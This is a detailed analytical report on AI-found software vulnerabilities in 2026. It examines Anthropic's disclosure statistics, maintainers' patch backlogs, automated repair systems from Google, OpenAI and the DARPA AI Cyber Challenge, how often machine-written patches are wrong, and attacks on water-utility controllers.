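The next drop comes from a shortage of people to check the findings. Six outside security firms do most of this work. For each finding, someone has to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report for the maintainers. The checkers had done this for 28% of the findings that the model rated as serious.

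Of the 1,752 findings that people checked, 165 were false alarms and 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic calculated that if the same share of the unchecked findings proved serious, the 6,202 would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate assumes the firms checked a representative sample. If they began with the most convincing reports, a smaller share of the rest will prove serious.

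Not all of the 530 reported flaws are among the 1,094, because some maintainers had asked Anthropic for its findings without waiting for a check. Anthropic had sent them 1,129 findings, of which the model rated 175 as serious. Those 175 are in the 530, which leaves about 355 that came through review. Another 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them, so maintainers did not yet know about roughly 70% of the serious flaws that people had confirmed. (Together, 355 and 827 slightly exceed 1,094, probably because reviewers raised the severity of some findings that the model had rated lower.)

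Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%. Many of the reports were still within the 90-day limit, and Anthropic pointed out that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it would leave out the slowest ones.

The 90-day limit does not fully explain why so few of the reported flaws have been patched. Anthropic replaces the numbers on its public dashboard at each update, but *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, reproduces the May version, which listed 1,596 reports of all severities to 281 projects. By 2 November, more than five months later, Anthropic knew of 629 patches in total. Even if all of them fixed flaws reported by May, they would cover only 39% of the 1,596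 reports. Some of the remaining reports were false alarms or duplicates, but the others had all been made more than 90 days earlier.

### What share had maintainers fixed by November?

Anthropic's dashboard (2026), updated on 2 November, showed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, 1,862 after review and 3,225 directly, and maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws.

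A week later VulnCheck published a far smaller number of fixes and called the result "a staggering failure". It used the disclosure ledger, a list on the same site of the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck counted 7,349 entries, which it described as findings made public, and 217 of them were marked fixed. Fifteen of those fixes had appeared since its September count, while the total number of findings had grown by 11,813.

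The share that maintainers had fixed depends on which count of fixes one uses and what one divides it by.

| Fixes as a share of | Number | Ledger (217 fixed) | Dashboard (629 patched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 37,966 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Ledger entries | 7,349 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 5,087 | 4.3% | 12.4% |

VulnCheck compared the smallest count of fixes with the largest total. This is a poor measure of how maintainers have responded, because Anthropic had not yet reported 32,879 of the candidates, and maintainers can't fix what nobody has told them about. The bottom row is the right measure of their response. The top row is closer to what matters to a user of the software, since an attacker can exploit a flaw whether or not Anthropic has reported it. But it counts every unconfirmed candidate as a flaw, so it overstates the problem.

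"Made public" also overstates how much the ledger reveals. Until Anthropic notifies the maintainers, an entry contains only a date and a hash of the description. The project's name appears only after the disclosure period ends.

The ledger almost certainly omits many fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. The dashboard's count has since risen to 629 and the ledger's to 217. The ledger also went about three months without an update over the summer. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. A CVE does not prove that a patch exists, but software makers usually publish the two together. The dashboard's 629 is therefore the better figure, though it may also be low, because Anthropic has to search for unannounced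 patches.

Anthropic is still at fault for the discrepancy. It set up the ledger so that outsiders could check its claims, and they cannot do that if its two records disagree by a factor of three.

### Duplicates, severity and VulnCheck's own interest

Between September and November the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck took the rise as confirmation of an earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic withheld them, but under this definition it is little evidence of what rival researchers found. Anthropic had already sent out many of these duplicates as reports, so some maintainers received the same flaw more than once. It lowered three of its published totals when it noticed.

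Other evidence supports VulnCheck's warning better. In September, Garrity found 18 published entries where the patch was older than Anthropic's report. Garrity's earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, mentioned a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that the security company Aisle had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

VulnCheck was also suspicious of the true positive rate, which rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November. Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives, along with real bugs that a maintainer will never fix because, for instance, no attacker could reach the faulty code. The rate shows that the model seldom invents bugs, but it is a much weaker measure of how many reports are worth a maintainer's time. Anthropic itself recommends the number of patches as a more reliable measure.

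The severity ratings have a similar weakness. Among flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Of 1,430 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, the outside firms kept 96% at that level in November, up from 62% in May. This increase may be due more to selection than to a better model. The November figure includes only findings that reached the ledger, and because Anthropic reports serious findings first, those that the reviewers downgraded were less likely to get there.

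VulnCheck sells data that helps customers decide which vulnerabilities to deal with first, so it benefits if readers conclude that raw counts are misleading and that most new flaws can wait. Anthropic, which sells a code scanner and access to the models behind it, benefits from the opposite conclusion. VulnCheck keeps its list of CVEs in public, where anyone can correct it, and its arithmetic is sound, but it misinterpreted "fixed" and "duplicate". Correcting those mistakes roughly triples the number of fixes and still leaves 4,458 reports without a known patch.

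### The backlog arithmetic

Suppose scanners find 1,000 real flaws a month and maintainers can fix 100. The backlog grows by 900 a month and reaches 10,800 after a year. A more accurate scanner would not help, because all 1,000 flaws are already real, and a scanner that finds more flaws would make the backlog grow faster. The backlog shrinks only if maintainers fix flaws faster, programmers introduce fewer, or somebody decides that many of them do not need fixing.

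The invented repair rate is close to the actual one. Known patches rose from 97 on 22 May to 629 on 2 November, or about 99 a month. Meanwhile, Anthropic sent maintainers about 650 reports a month, not counting duplicates it later removed, so the number of reports without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The 208 patches added after VulnCheck's September count took about two months, so patching had not sped up by the autumn.

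Anthropic also has a growing backlog of candidate flaws that it has not yet reported. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its 23,019 candidates at its pace so far, assuming no new ones arrived. But the models produced about 2,800 more each month, over four times as many as Anthropic reported, and the number of unreported candidates grew from about 21,400 to 32,900.

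These queues mix serious flaws with trivial ones, and some of the candidates will turn out to be false. Finding 50 flaws in a project doesn't make it easier to attack, provided the list stays secret, and it lets maintainers start with the worst. The flow of reports should also slow as old flaws run out. But while repairs stay at 100 a month, the number of discoveries can't be used as a measure of security.

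Another sign of strain is that maintainers are acknowledging a smaller share of reports. In May they had acknowledged 1,451 of the 1,596 reports (91%), according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). By November the share was 71%. Some of the newer reports had probably just arrived, but maintainers who are behind on earlier reports also have little reason to open new ones.

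### What each report costs a maintainer

Maintainers' complaints about AI have changed. Through 2025 they mostly objected to "slop", their word for confident reports of flaws that did not exist. In April 2026 Willison quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer, as saying that "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". Kroah-Hartman said the reports were now good and real, and that every open-source project was getting them. Daniel Stenberg of curl, the data-transfer tool, described a similar change and was spending hours a day on the reports.

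Good reports can take longer to handle than bad ones, since a maintainer can dismiss nonsense quickly. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's security team handles reports. Several of the team's seven experienced maintainers usually work on each one. They decide whether the problem is real, test any code that came with the report and question the sender, which takes from hours to several days. If the flaw is a vulnerability, they agree on its severity and write a first patch. At the time, curl received three or four reports a week, and only a small fraction were valid.

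In the slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that reports are easy to generate but hard to process, and that they rarely contain fixes. AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding which ones matter for security. Different people also run the same tools and report the same flaw. curl had stopped paying rewards for reports in February after receiving too many low-quality ones, but reports returned in large numbers, and this time most were good.

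Stenberg also notes that once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. That affects what kind of help would be useful. A team with 100 hours a month might spend six hours assessing each report and two hours fixing each real flaw. If half the reports are real, each fix takes 14 hours and the team manages about seven a month. A scanner that reported only real flaws would raise that to between 12 and 13. Ready-made patches that took none of the team's time would raise it only to about eight if the scanner stayed as unreliable as before. This team would therefore benefit more from a more accurate scanner than from ready-made patches, though neither comes close to closing a tenfold gap. A project whose flaws are easy to assess but hard to fix would benefit more from the patches.

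### OSS Scanner

In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said that it had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months but that people had been able to review only about 6,000. On 8 October 2026 it began offering maintainers a way to get findings without waiting for that review. The service, OSS Scanner, uses Anthropic's strongest models to scan a project for free and sends the findings straight to its maintainers.

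A project's core maintainers apply by adding it to a public list. Anthropic looks for established projects that are important to infrastructure or to users' security. The two volunteers with the file-unpacking library might well qualify, because their code handles files from strangers and other products depend on it. They would receive a first batch of reports by email. Each would explain a suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and some would include a proposed patch. Later scans look for new flaws and for old ones the first scan missed. The volunteers could tell Anthropic which inputs an attacker might control and how they rate a flaw's severity. They could also pause the reports or leave the programme.

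*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that unreviewed findings carry no 90-day deadline. A deadline may start only if Anthropic later confirms the finding through its ordinary process. This spares volunteers from having to disprove false alarms before a deadline, but it also removes the pressure to act, so a real flaw could sit in an unread email indefinitely.

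Anthropic had penetration testers check 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version, in 48 projects. The testers found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but already known, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but considered Anthropic's, including raw model output, as good as those from people and sometimes better. Reports with a working exploit were especially welcome because an engineer could verify them right away.

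The service moves the work of checking findings from firms that Anthropic hired to maintainers, who are often unpaid. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says openly that the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified serious reports and want to go further. It is therefore least useful to projects run by one overworked volunteer, where unfixed flaws are most likely to pile up. Taking part is voluntary, though, and some maintainers may prefer getting raw findings early to getting a confirmed report six months later.

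### How curl's maintainers judged 45 reports

curl joined at the end of October. On 5 November its maintainers received an email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities at once, along with 23 ordinary bugs. At the rate of September 2025, that was about three months' worth of reports. Claude had rated one of the 45 as medium and the rest as low.

Stenberg entered the reports one at a time in curl's public bug tracker, over several days to avoid overloading the team. The project now handles minor vulnerabilities there so that outsiders can help. When VulnCheck looked, 34 of the reports were visible. The team had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet judged the other nine. VulnCheck cited these results as a further reason to doubt Anthropic's true positive rate.

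The team finished its first assessment soon afterwards. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives a final count of five vulnerabilities, all low severity, so the team had evidently changed its mind about one. Another 36 reports described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities, three described things that were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Its suggested fix would have replaced correct code with a version that introduced the flaw the report warned about.

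Curl accepted only 11% of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, but 41 of them (91%) identified something that needed fixing. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Of these reports, 80% described bugs that were not vulnerabilities, compared with about 43% of ordinary reports to curl that year. Part of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a low-severity vulnerability.

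This result is compatible with Anthropic's test of 97 findings, because that test covered only high and critical ones and curl received none of those. It is also weak evidence about the 94.2% rate, which applies to findings that outside firms had reviewed. But it shows, as those figures do not, that a scanner can do well on serious flaws and still send a well-maintained project dozens of reports about problems that, as Stenberg observed, no user has ever run into.

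Each of those reports still took work, and the texts were too long even when the bug was simple. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. On 18 November, eleven of the bugs were still open, and maintainers had not looked at the 23 ordinary ones. Stenberg said the curl project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

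curl is not a typical project. Few programs have had as much scrutiny, and this was not even its first encounter with Anthropic's findings, so there may have been little left to find. Much of what there was had gone to Aisle, whose engineers had spent about a year pointing their own AI tools at the code. That work led to 35 published CVEs, more than any other group or person had ever found in curl. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, had "nothing but positive experiences" to report. Aisle's people check what their tools find, and they have also written several dozen changes to curl themselves. With a year's head start they had easier pickings than OSS Scanner, so the two totals are not a fair contest between tools. But for a maintainer, a finding that comes with a skilled colleague attached is a different thing from a finding that comes in a batch of 45.

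### Filtering before the maintainer sees it

Other organisations have tried to check AI findings themselves before reporting them to maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in the autumn in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. An average of about 16 reports per project is still a lot of work, but maintainers don't have to filter out the noise themselves.

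Before scanning a project, the security team at the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after a large family of open-source projects, reviews its threat model, a description of what the software is supposed to withstand and from whom. If, under the threat model, only trusted administrators can edit a settings file, the scanner need not report that a malicious settings file causes a crash. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less, because the analysis no longer rediscovered deliberate design decisions. Maintainers could also set aside findings outside the threat model.

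This directly addresses the complaint from curl's maintainers that bugs were being confused with vulnerabilities. OSS Scanner accepts similar guidance from maintainers. But somebody has to write and check the threat model first, which is easier for a foundation with a security team than for two volunteers.

### Money, credits and people

The companies whose models find the flaws have paid for some of the help in fixing them. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Atlantic Council says the money is specifically to help maintainers assess and fix the influx of reports, and calls it "a genuine start". At an assumed cost of $150,000 per person per year, the grants would pay for about 83 people for a year, while Anthropic alone had sent reports to 680 projects by November.

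Anthropic's $4 million in donations at the launch of Glasswing was also in cash. Its largest contribution since then is the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, which it set up in August for organisations that help maintainers to secure their projects. SecurityWeek reports that this fund consists of credits for using Claude rather than cash. Credits can pay for a model to sort reports or draft patches, but not for the hours a maintainer spends deciding whether to trust the result. The six outside firms supply skilled people, but those people confirm flaws for Anthropic, and each confirmed flaw adds to the maintainers' work.

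According to TNW (2026), the fund will support three kinds of work: patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching so that other projects can copy the method, and developing designs that prevent whole classes of attack. The first two speed up repairs, while the third could reduce the number of flaws that need repair. For example, if the volunteers rewrote their library in a language that checks the size of every copy, a false length in a file's header could no longer overwrite memory, so nobody would have to report, assess or patch that kind of mistake.

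## Automated repair at Google and OpenAI

Few projects have the resources for a rewrite, so someone still has to fix most flaws one at a time. Google and OpenAI have built systems that find flaws and write patches for them, and both companies still have people review the results. Such systems can often produce a patch within an hour for a few dollars. Checking that the patch is correct is harder, because a faulty patch can pass all the tests run on it.

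### How a system writes a fix

*PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for automated repair systems, divides repair into three stages: locating the flaw, writing a patch and validating it. The two volunteers' file-unpacking library shows what each stage involves and how it can go wrong.

The system starts with a possible flaw and looks for the code involved. It then builds the library on a temporary machine with no access to anything valuable, and uses it to open a file whose header gives a name length of 4,000. The library crashes, which confirms that the flaw is real and gives the system a way to test a patch.

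Suppose the library crashes only after it has copied the name. The extra bytes overwrite a memory address stored nearby, and the crash happens later, when the function that lists the archive's contents tries to use that address. The crash report names the listing function, so the system adds a line there that skips any entry with an invalid address. When the system opens the file again, nothing crashes, and the project's own tests pass because none includes a name longer than 256 bytes.

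But the patch has removed only the symptom, because the library still copies 4,000 bytes into a space meant for 256. An attacker who puts a valid address in the right place gets past the new line and may still take over the hospital's computer. The patch also gives anyone reading the public code a hint about where to look.

A careful system would have used a debugger to trace the bad address back to the copying step, and put the length check there. It would then test the patch on the original malformed file and many others. It would also run valid files through the old and new versions and compare the results, in case the patch had stopped the crash by breaking something useful. If a check failed, it would revise the patch and start again. It would show the volunteers the patch, with the evidence for it, only after every check had passed.

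*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes a real case of this kind in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler should pack a function's arguments into a list when there are 15 or more, but it sometimes failed to because of one wrong number. The part of mruby that runs programs then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it should not have. An AI agent added a check where the crash occurred, and the test file no longer caused a crash. But similar code could still trigger the flaw by another route, and some programs could run with the wrong arguments without any warning.

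### Big Sleep and CodeMender

Google built separate systems for finding vulnerabilities and fixing them. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, developed Big Sleep with Project Zero to search for unknown vulnerabilities. Google's *A summer of security* dates Big Sleep's first real find to November 2024. In 2025, Google's threat analysts and Big Sleep together identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. Only attackers knew about the flaw, and they were about to use it. Google Cloud believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a vulnerability, though the agent had help from the analysts, whose intelligence pointed to the threat.

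CodeMender, announced in October 2025, is an agent that writes fixes for security flaws. It runs on Google's Gemini models and can use a debugger, fuzzers and other tools for analysing code (Popa and Flynn, 2025, *Introducing CodeMender*). A separate model compares the code before and after a fix to look for unintended changes. In one example, the crash report showed a memory overflow, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested elements in an XML file. Over six months, Google got 72 of CodeMender's fixes into open-source projects, after human researchers had reviewed each one.

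CodeMender can also protect code against a whole class of flaws. Google used it to annotate parts of libwebp, an image library, so that the compiler adds length checks. Attackers had earlier used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner doing anything. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made that flaw unexploitable, along with most other overflows in the annotated code. The volunteers could get the same protection without rewriting their library in another language.

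On 29 July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. When the fuzzer finds a crash, CodeMender looks for the cause and attaches a tested patch to the report (Kilian and Ingram, *From Finding to Fixing*, 2026). If a project restricts AI-written code, Google sends no patch. During the trial period Google's engineers also review each patch.

The service covers only memory flaws in C and C++. These suit the method because the fuzzer has already found an input that proves the flaw exists, whereas a missing permission check may never cause a crash. Kilian and Ingram did not report how many patches maintainers had accepted. They call the engineers' review temporary, and without it maintainers would have to rely on the automatic tests or check everything themselves.

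Google began offering CodeMender to businesses as a managed product that same month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Customers' developers still review and apply the patches.

Google's largest published result is for Chrome. Paganini (2026), in *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*, reports that the Chrome team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. The team had built an agent that uses Gemini to search Chrome's code, and AI helped with the fixes. The total does not separate the models' work from the engineers', but it counts repairs Google shipped, which makes it more useful than a count of bugs found.

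### Codex Security and the Defense Factory

OpenAI's Codex Security finds software flaws and proposes fixes. According to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026), it grew out of Aardvark, an agent OpenAI was testing in 2025, and it tests suspected flaws in a sandbox before proposing a fix. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that between March and June the tool scanned more than 30 million commits, or recorded changes, in over 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged over 500,000 to be fixed.

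The 70,000 figure deserves more weight than the other because OpenAI did not explain how the software reached its judgement, and a scanner may stop detecting a flaw because somebody moved the code. Neither figure shows how many of the fixes Codex wrote.

At the start of September, OpenAI described how it was applying these tools to its own systems, in what it calls a Defense Factory. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company later declared an internal "code red". OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that more than 250 people worked on the resulting security sprint, across over 100 service areas. (The defender's window is OpenAI's term for the limited period when defenders have better AI than most attackers.) The sprint became the basis for a continuous five-stage process.

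| Stage | What the agents do | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Link running systems to their code and owners | None |
| Discovery | Scan code and collect existing reports | 37% of findings were duplicates |
| Validation | Try to reproduce each flaw in an isolated copy | 19.5% reproduced; 0.81% false positives afterwards |
| Ownership | Find the team responsible | 90.6% of assignments accepted |
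| Repair | Write and test a patch, then retest it once deployed | 0.53% of fixes rolled back |

A central control system starts the isolated copies, holds the passwords and enforces the rules. Each copy exists for only one run, so nothing left over from one test can distort the next. Other software tracks the findings and monitors the agents. The agents record what they learn about a system in a shared file, SECURITY.md, so they do not have to start over in later runs.

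Getting the isolated copies to work was a major constraint. A missing component could stop a test from running, and the engineers had to learn not to mistake this for evidence that a flaw did not exist. The agents' severity ratings also changed with the wording of their instructions, so the engineers kept the wording constant and recorded human reviewers' decisions for comparison. They stopped sending findings to other teams until the agents got better at spotting duplicates. They decided separately how much work an agent could do and what it could change.

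Validation probably saved the most human effort. Without it, engineers would have had to review about five findings for each one that the agents reproduced. Some of the other four may have been real flaws that the test environment could not trigger.

The low rollback rate is good evidence that the patches seldom broke anything important, but much weaker evidence that they removed the flaws. People roll back a patch when it causes trouble, and the bad patch in the listing function would have caused none. Retesting the deployed fix, particularly with new attacks, is a better check, but OpenAI published no failure rate for those retests.

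OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* suggests that other companies spend six weeks setting up something similar, and pause less important work to free the staff. It cites the finance company Ramp, which fixed about 100 issues in six days with agents writing the patches and people reviewing them. *The Defender's Window* gives a much smaller example, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked ChatGPT to check his personal website. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Repair was especially easy in this case because Brockman owned the site and had no other team to consult.

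### The AI Cyber Challenge

These companies chose which of their own results to publish, so the best public test of automated repair is still the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, which ended in August 2025. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems had to work without human help for about 143 hours. Each finalist had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models.

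The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects, including curl. They wrote most of them by hand so that models could not recall the fixes from their training data. Teams scored up to six points for a patch and up to two for an input that proved a flaw existed. They scored more for early answers and were penalised for too many wrong ones. The organisers also tested each patch against the inputs that all the teams had found, so a system could not rely on blocking only the inputs it had found itself.

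Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier they had found 37% and patched 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 25 real flaws that nobody had planted and patched 12 of them, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the contest.

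In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney defines DARPA's figure of about $152 per task as the cost of any one success, which could be a patch, proof of a flaw, a correct verdict on somebody else's report, or a set of linked findings. The teams spent $359,000 in all. Dividing that by the 43 repaired flaws gives about $8,300 each, but this is too high for a single patch because several teams often fixed the same flaw and much of the money went on searching. The real cost of a patch probably lies between $152 and $8,300.

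The final also tested whether the systems could keep running. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the winning Team Atlanta's lead to its system running after close rivals' systems had stopped. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the team. They later gave two simple AI agents the inputs that triggered the planted flaws. Under these easier conditions, the agents correctly patched 31 and 33 of the 63 flaws. Both agents used a model from February 2025, so neither their results nor the contest's are a good guide to the limits of current models.

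All seven teams agreed to publish their systems, but they had built them for large cloud budgets, which few volunteers have. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes a framework that runs the systems on local machines and lets them exchange findings and patches. The Open Source Security Foundation adopted the framework in April 2026, as Diecks announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (2026). By then it had helped find 25 flaws in 16 projects, according to daily.dev's *Welcoming OSS-CRS to OpenSSF*.

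The fourth-placed team's system, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43, and 36 have patches in the official code, some of which the maintainers may have written themselves. The share patched is far higher than in Anthropic's open-source scans, perhaps partly because maintainers can manage an average of two or three flaws per project.

### How often a passing patch is wrong

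Zhang and colleagues had two people review the simple agents' patches by hand. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 of the planted flaws, but the reviewers found the patches wrong for 20 of them (38%). The second agent's patches passed for 57 flaws and were wrong for 26 (46%). Some patches stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of rounds but left the faulty logic in place. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program leaked memory.

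In the contest, 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, as were 79% of those from Trail of Bits, which came second. Two other teams scored only 32% and 23%, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two projects. The more accurate systems tested patches against several inputs, fuzzed the patched program briefly, or had a model criticise the patch.

PatchBench makes these checks much stricter. Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 repair tasks in C and C++ projects. They generated more inputs that triggered each flaw, as well as harmless inputs on which the patched program had to behave like a correctly repaired version. The table shows some of the results.

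| Agent | Blocked the original crash | Blocked related crashes too | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta's system) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |

If a developer had checked only the original crash, about four in ten of the leading agents' accepted patches would have been wrong. Giving the agents up to five times the budget barely helped, and 67 of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

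However, these tasks are harder than ordinary repairs. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report. They also moved old flaws into newer, altered code, because on an existing benchmark about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely matched the developers' own, probably because the agents had memorised them. The 59% is therefore a fair measure of the leading agent's success on difficult repairs, but probably too low for the average repair.

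Testing a patch against a single attack is a weak test, even when the patch deals with the right part of the program. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent patch 101 known flaws and another attack the patches. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original attack. The patching agent then had to block each new attack as well. The resulting patches blocked 85% of a separate set of attacks that neither agent had seen, compared with 78% for patches that an agent wrote in one attempt with no attacks to test against. The average cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09, still far less than the cost of an hour of a maintainer's time.

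The main runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A stronger model might write better patches, but a stronger attacker might also break more of them.

Earlier results were worse. *Why LLMs Fail* (March 2026) rated 24.8% of its machine-written patches fully correct. Another 10.3% kept the program working but left it insecure. These patches are the riskiest to deploy because the program appears to be fine.

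People write bad patches too. An earlier survey with the same short title as Zhang and colleagues' paper, *SoK* (2025), cites an estimate that about 12% of security patches are defective: 7% do not fully fix the flaw and 5% introduce a new one. Iranmanesh and colleagues looked more closely and found attacks that still worked after the official fix for 40 of their 101 flaws. One was in plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives. In 2016 its maintainers tried to stop archives from writing files outside a chosen folder, but their fix compared only the opening characters of the folder's name, so an archive restricted to a folder called "target" could still write to a neighbouring one called "target_EVIL". The maintainers corrected this in 2025.

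Models sometimes write better patches than the official ones. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes a 2023 flaw in Apache InLong, where the maintainers' patch had left a related delete function unprotected. Some of the models' patches protected that function as well, although nobody had asked the models to look at it. The researchers confirmed that the officially patched version was still open to attack, and the maintainers fixed it in June 2026.

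The 12% for people and the roughly 40% for agents are not comparable, because PatchBench picked hard cases and tested patches more thoroughly than most projects do. Attacking a patch again before release costs a couple of dollars, which seems well worth it whether a person or an agent wrote the patch.

### From a finished patch to a protected computer

AI has clearly sped up patch writing. In 2025, systems working without human help averaged 45 minutes per patch. AI has also sped up the work just before patching, as the Defense Factory's agents reproduced flaws and found the responsible teams with less help from engineers.

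Acceptance depends more on who owns the code. Google could review, merge and release Chrome's fixes itself, and its jump in repairs is the best evidence that AI can speed up every step through release. The published numbers for other people's projects are much smaller, with CodeMender's 72 fixes in six months averaging 12 a month. In June OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, in which security researchers check AI findings and patches before maintainers see them. An initial five-day sprint got dozens of patches merged, but the researchers' work was essential to that result, so it is hard to say how much time the models saved. A maintainer who cannot trust a passing test still has to read the patch, and the error rates above are a good reason to do so.

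There is little sign that AI has sped up the installation of patches. Verizon's study found organisations taking longer to patch, even as models became better at writing fixes. At OpenAI, follow-up checks in the Defense Factory found a gap between the patches engineers had merged and the fixes running across the company's systems. OpenAI expanded these checks but did not let the software reopen cases automatically, because the company was still working out how to allow for deployment delays. OpenAI could at least inspect every machine involved, whereas the two volunteers cannot check whether the hospital has installed their patch and may not know that it uses their library.

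## Programmes for water, power and local government

In September and October 2026, weeks after attackers disrupted water supplies in several American states, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a programme to help protect operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. A water utility may have no safe time to switch off the computer that runs its pumps, whereas a hospital can usually restart a computer at night.

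### Why a pump controller stays unpatched

A hypothetical town of 3,000 people pumps its water from two wells into a tower. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches machines on and off, runs the pump. Its short program starts the pump when the water in the tower falls below three metres and stops it at six. A contractor fitted the controller fifteen years ago and added a cellular modem so that the town's only water operator could check the level from home.

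Fifteen years is not an unusual age for a controller. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that controllers and industrial networks can run a plant for decades, and that known flaws may stay open for years because operators often cannot take them offline. A bad update to this controller could do more harm than one to an office computer, because it could leave the tower empty or make it overflow. The operator would want to try the update on a spare controller first, but the town doesn't have one.

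There may also be no update to install, because manufacturers eventually stop writing patches for old devices. A model might find a flaw in the old controller within minutes, but the town would still have to buy a new controller and pay the contractor to move the program to it.

If the contractor left no record of the modem, the operator may not know that anyone on the internet can reach the controller. The contractor has probably set up neighbouring towns' systems in the same way, so an attacker who gets into one may be able to get into the others.

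### The attacks of July 2026

From 27 July, water utilities in at least seven states reported attacks on their controllers, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint warning by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. The attackers looked for two older series of Rockwell Automation controllers that were directly reachable from the internet. They changed the devices' network addresses and set new passwords.

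In the imagined town, the tower would have disappeared from the operator's screen because the controller's address had changed, and the new password would have kept the operator from changing it back. Some of the real utilities had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The damage depended partly on what each controller did and whether staff could run the equipment by hand. At least one organisation also found altered controller programs at several sites. Such changes could be harder to notice than a lockout.

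CISA (2026), the American government's cyber defence agency, reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It said the attackers were targeting utilities of all sizes. It warned that even well-run utilities needed to check their connections, because their records might not include modems fitted by suppliers.

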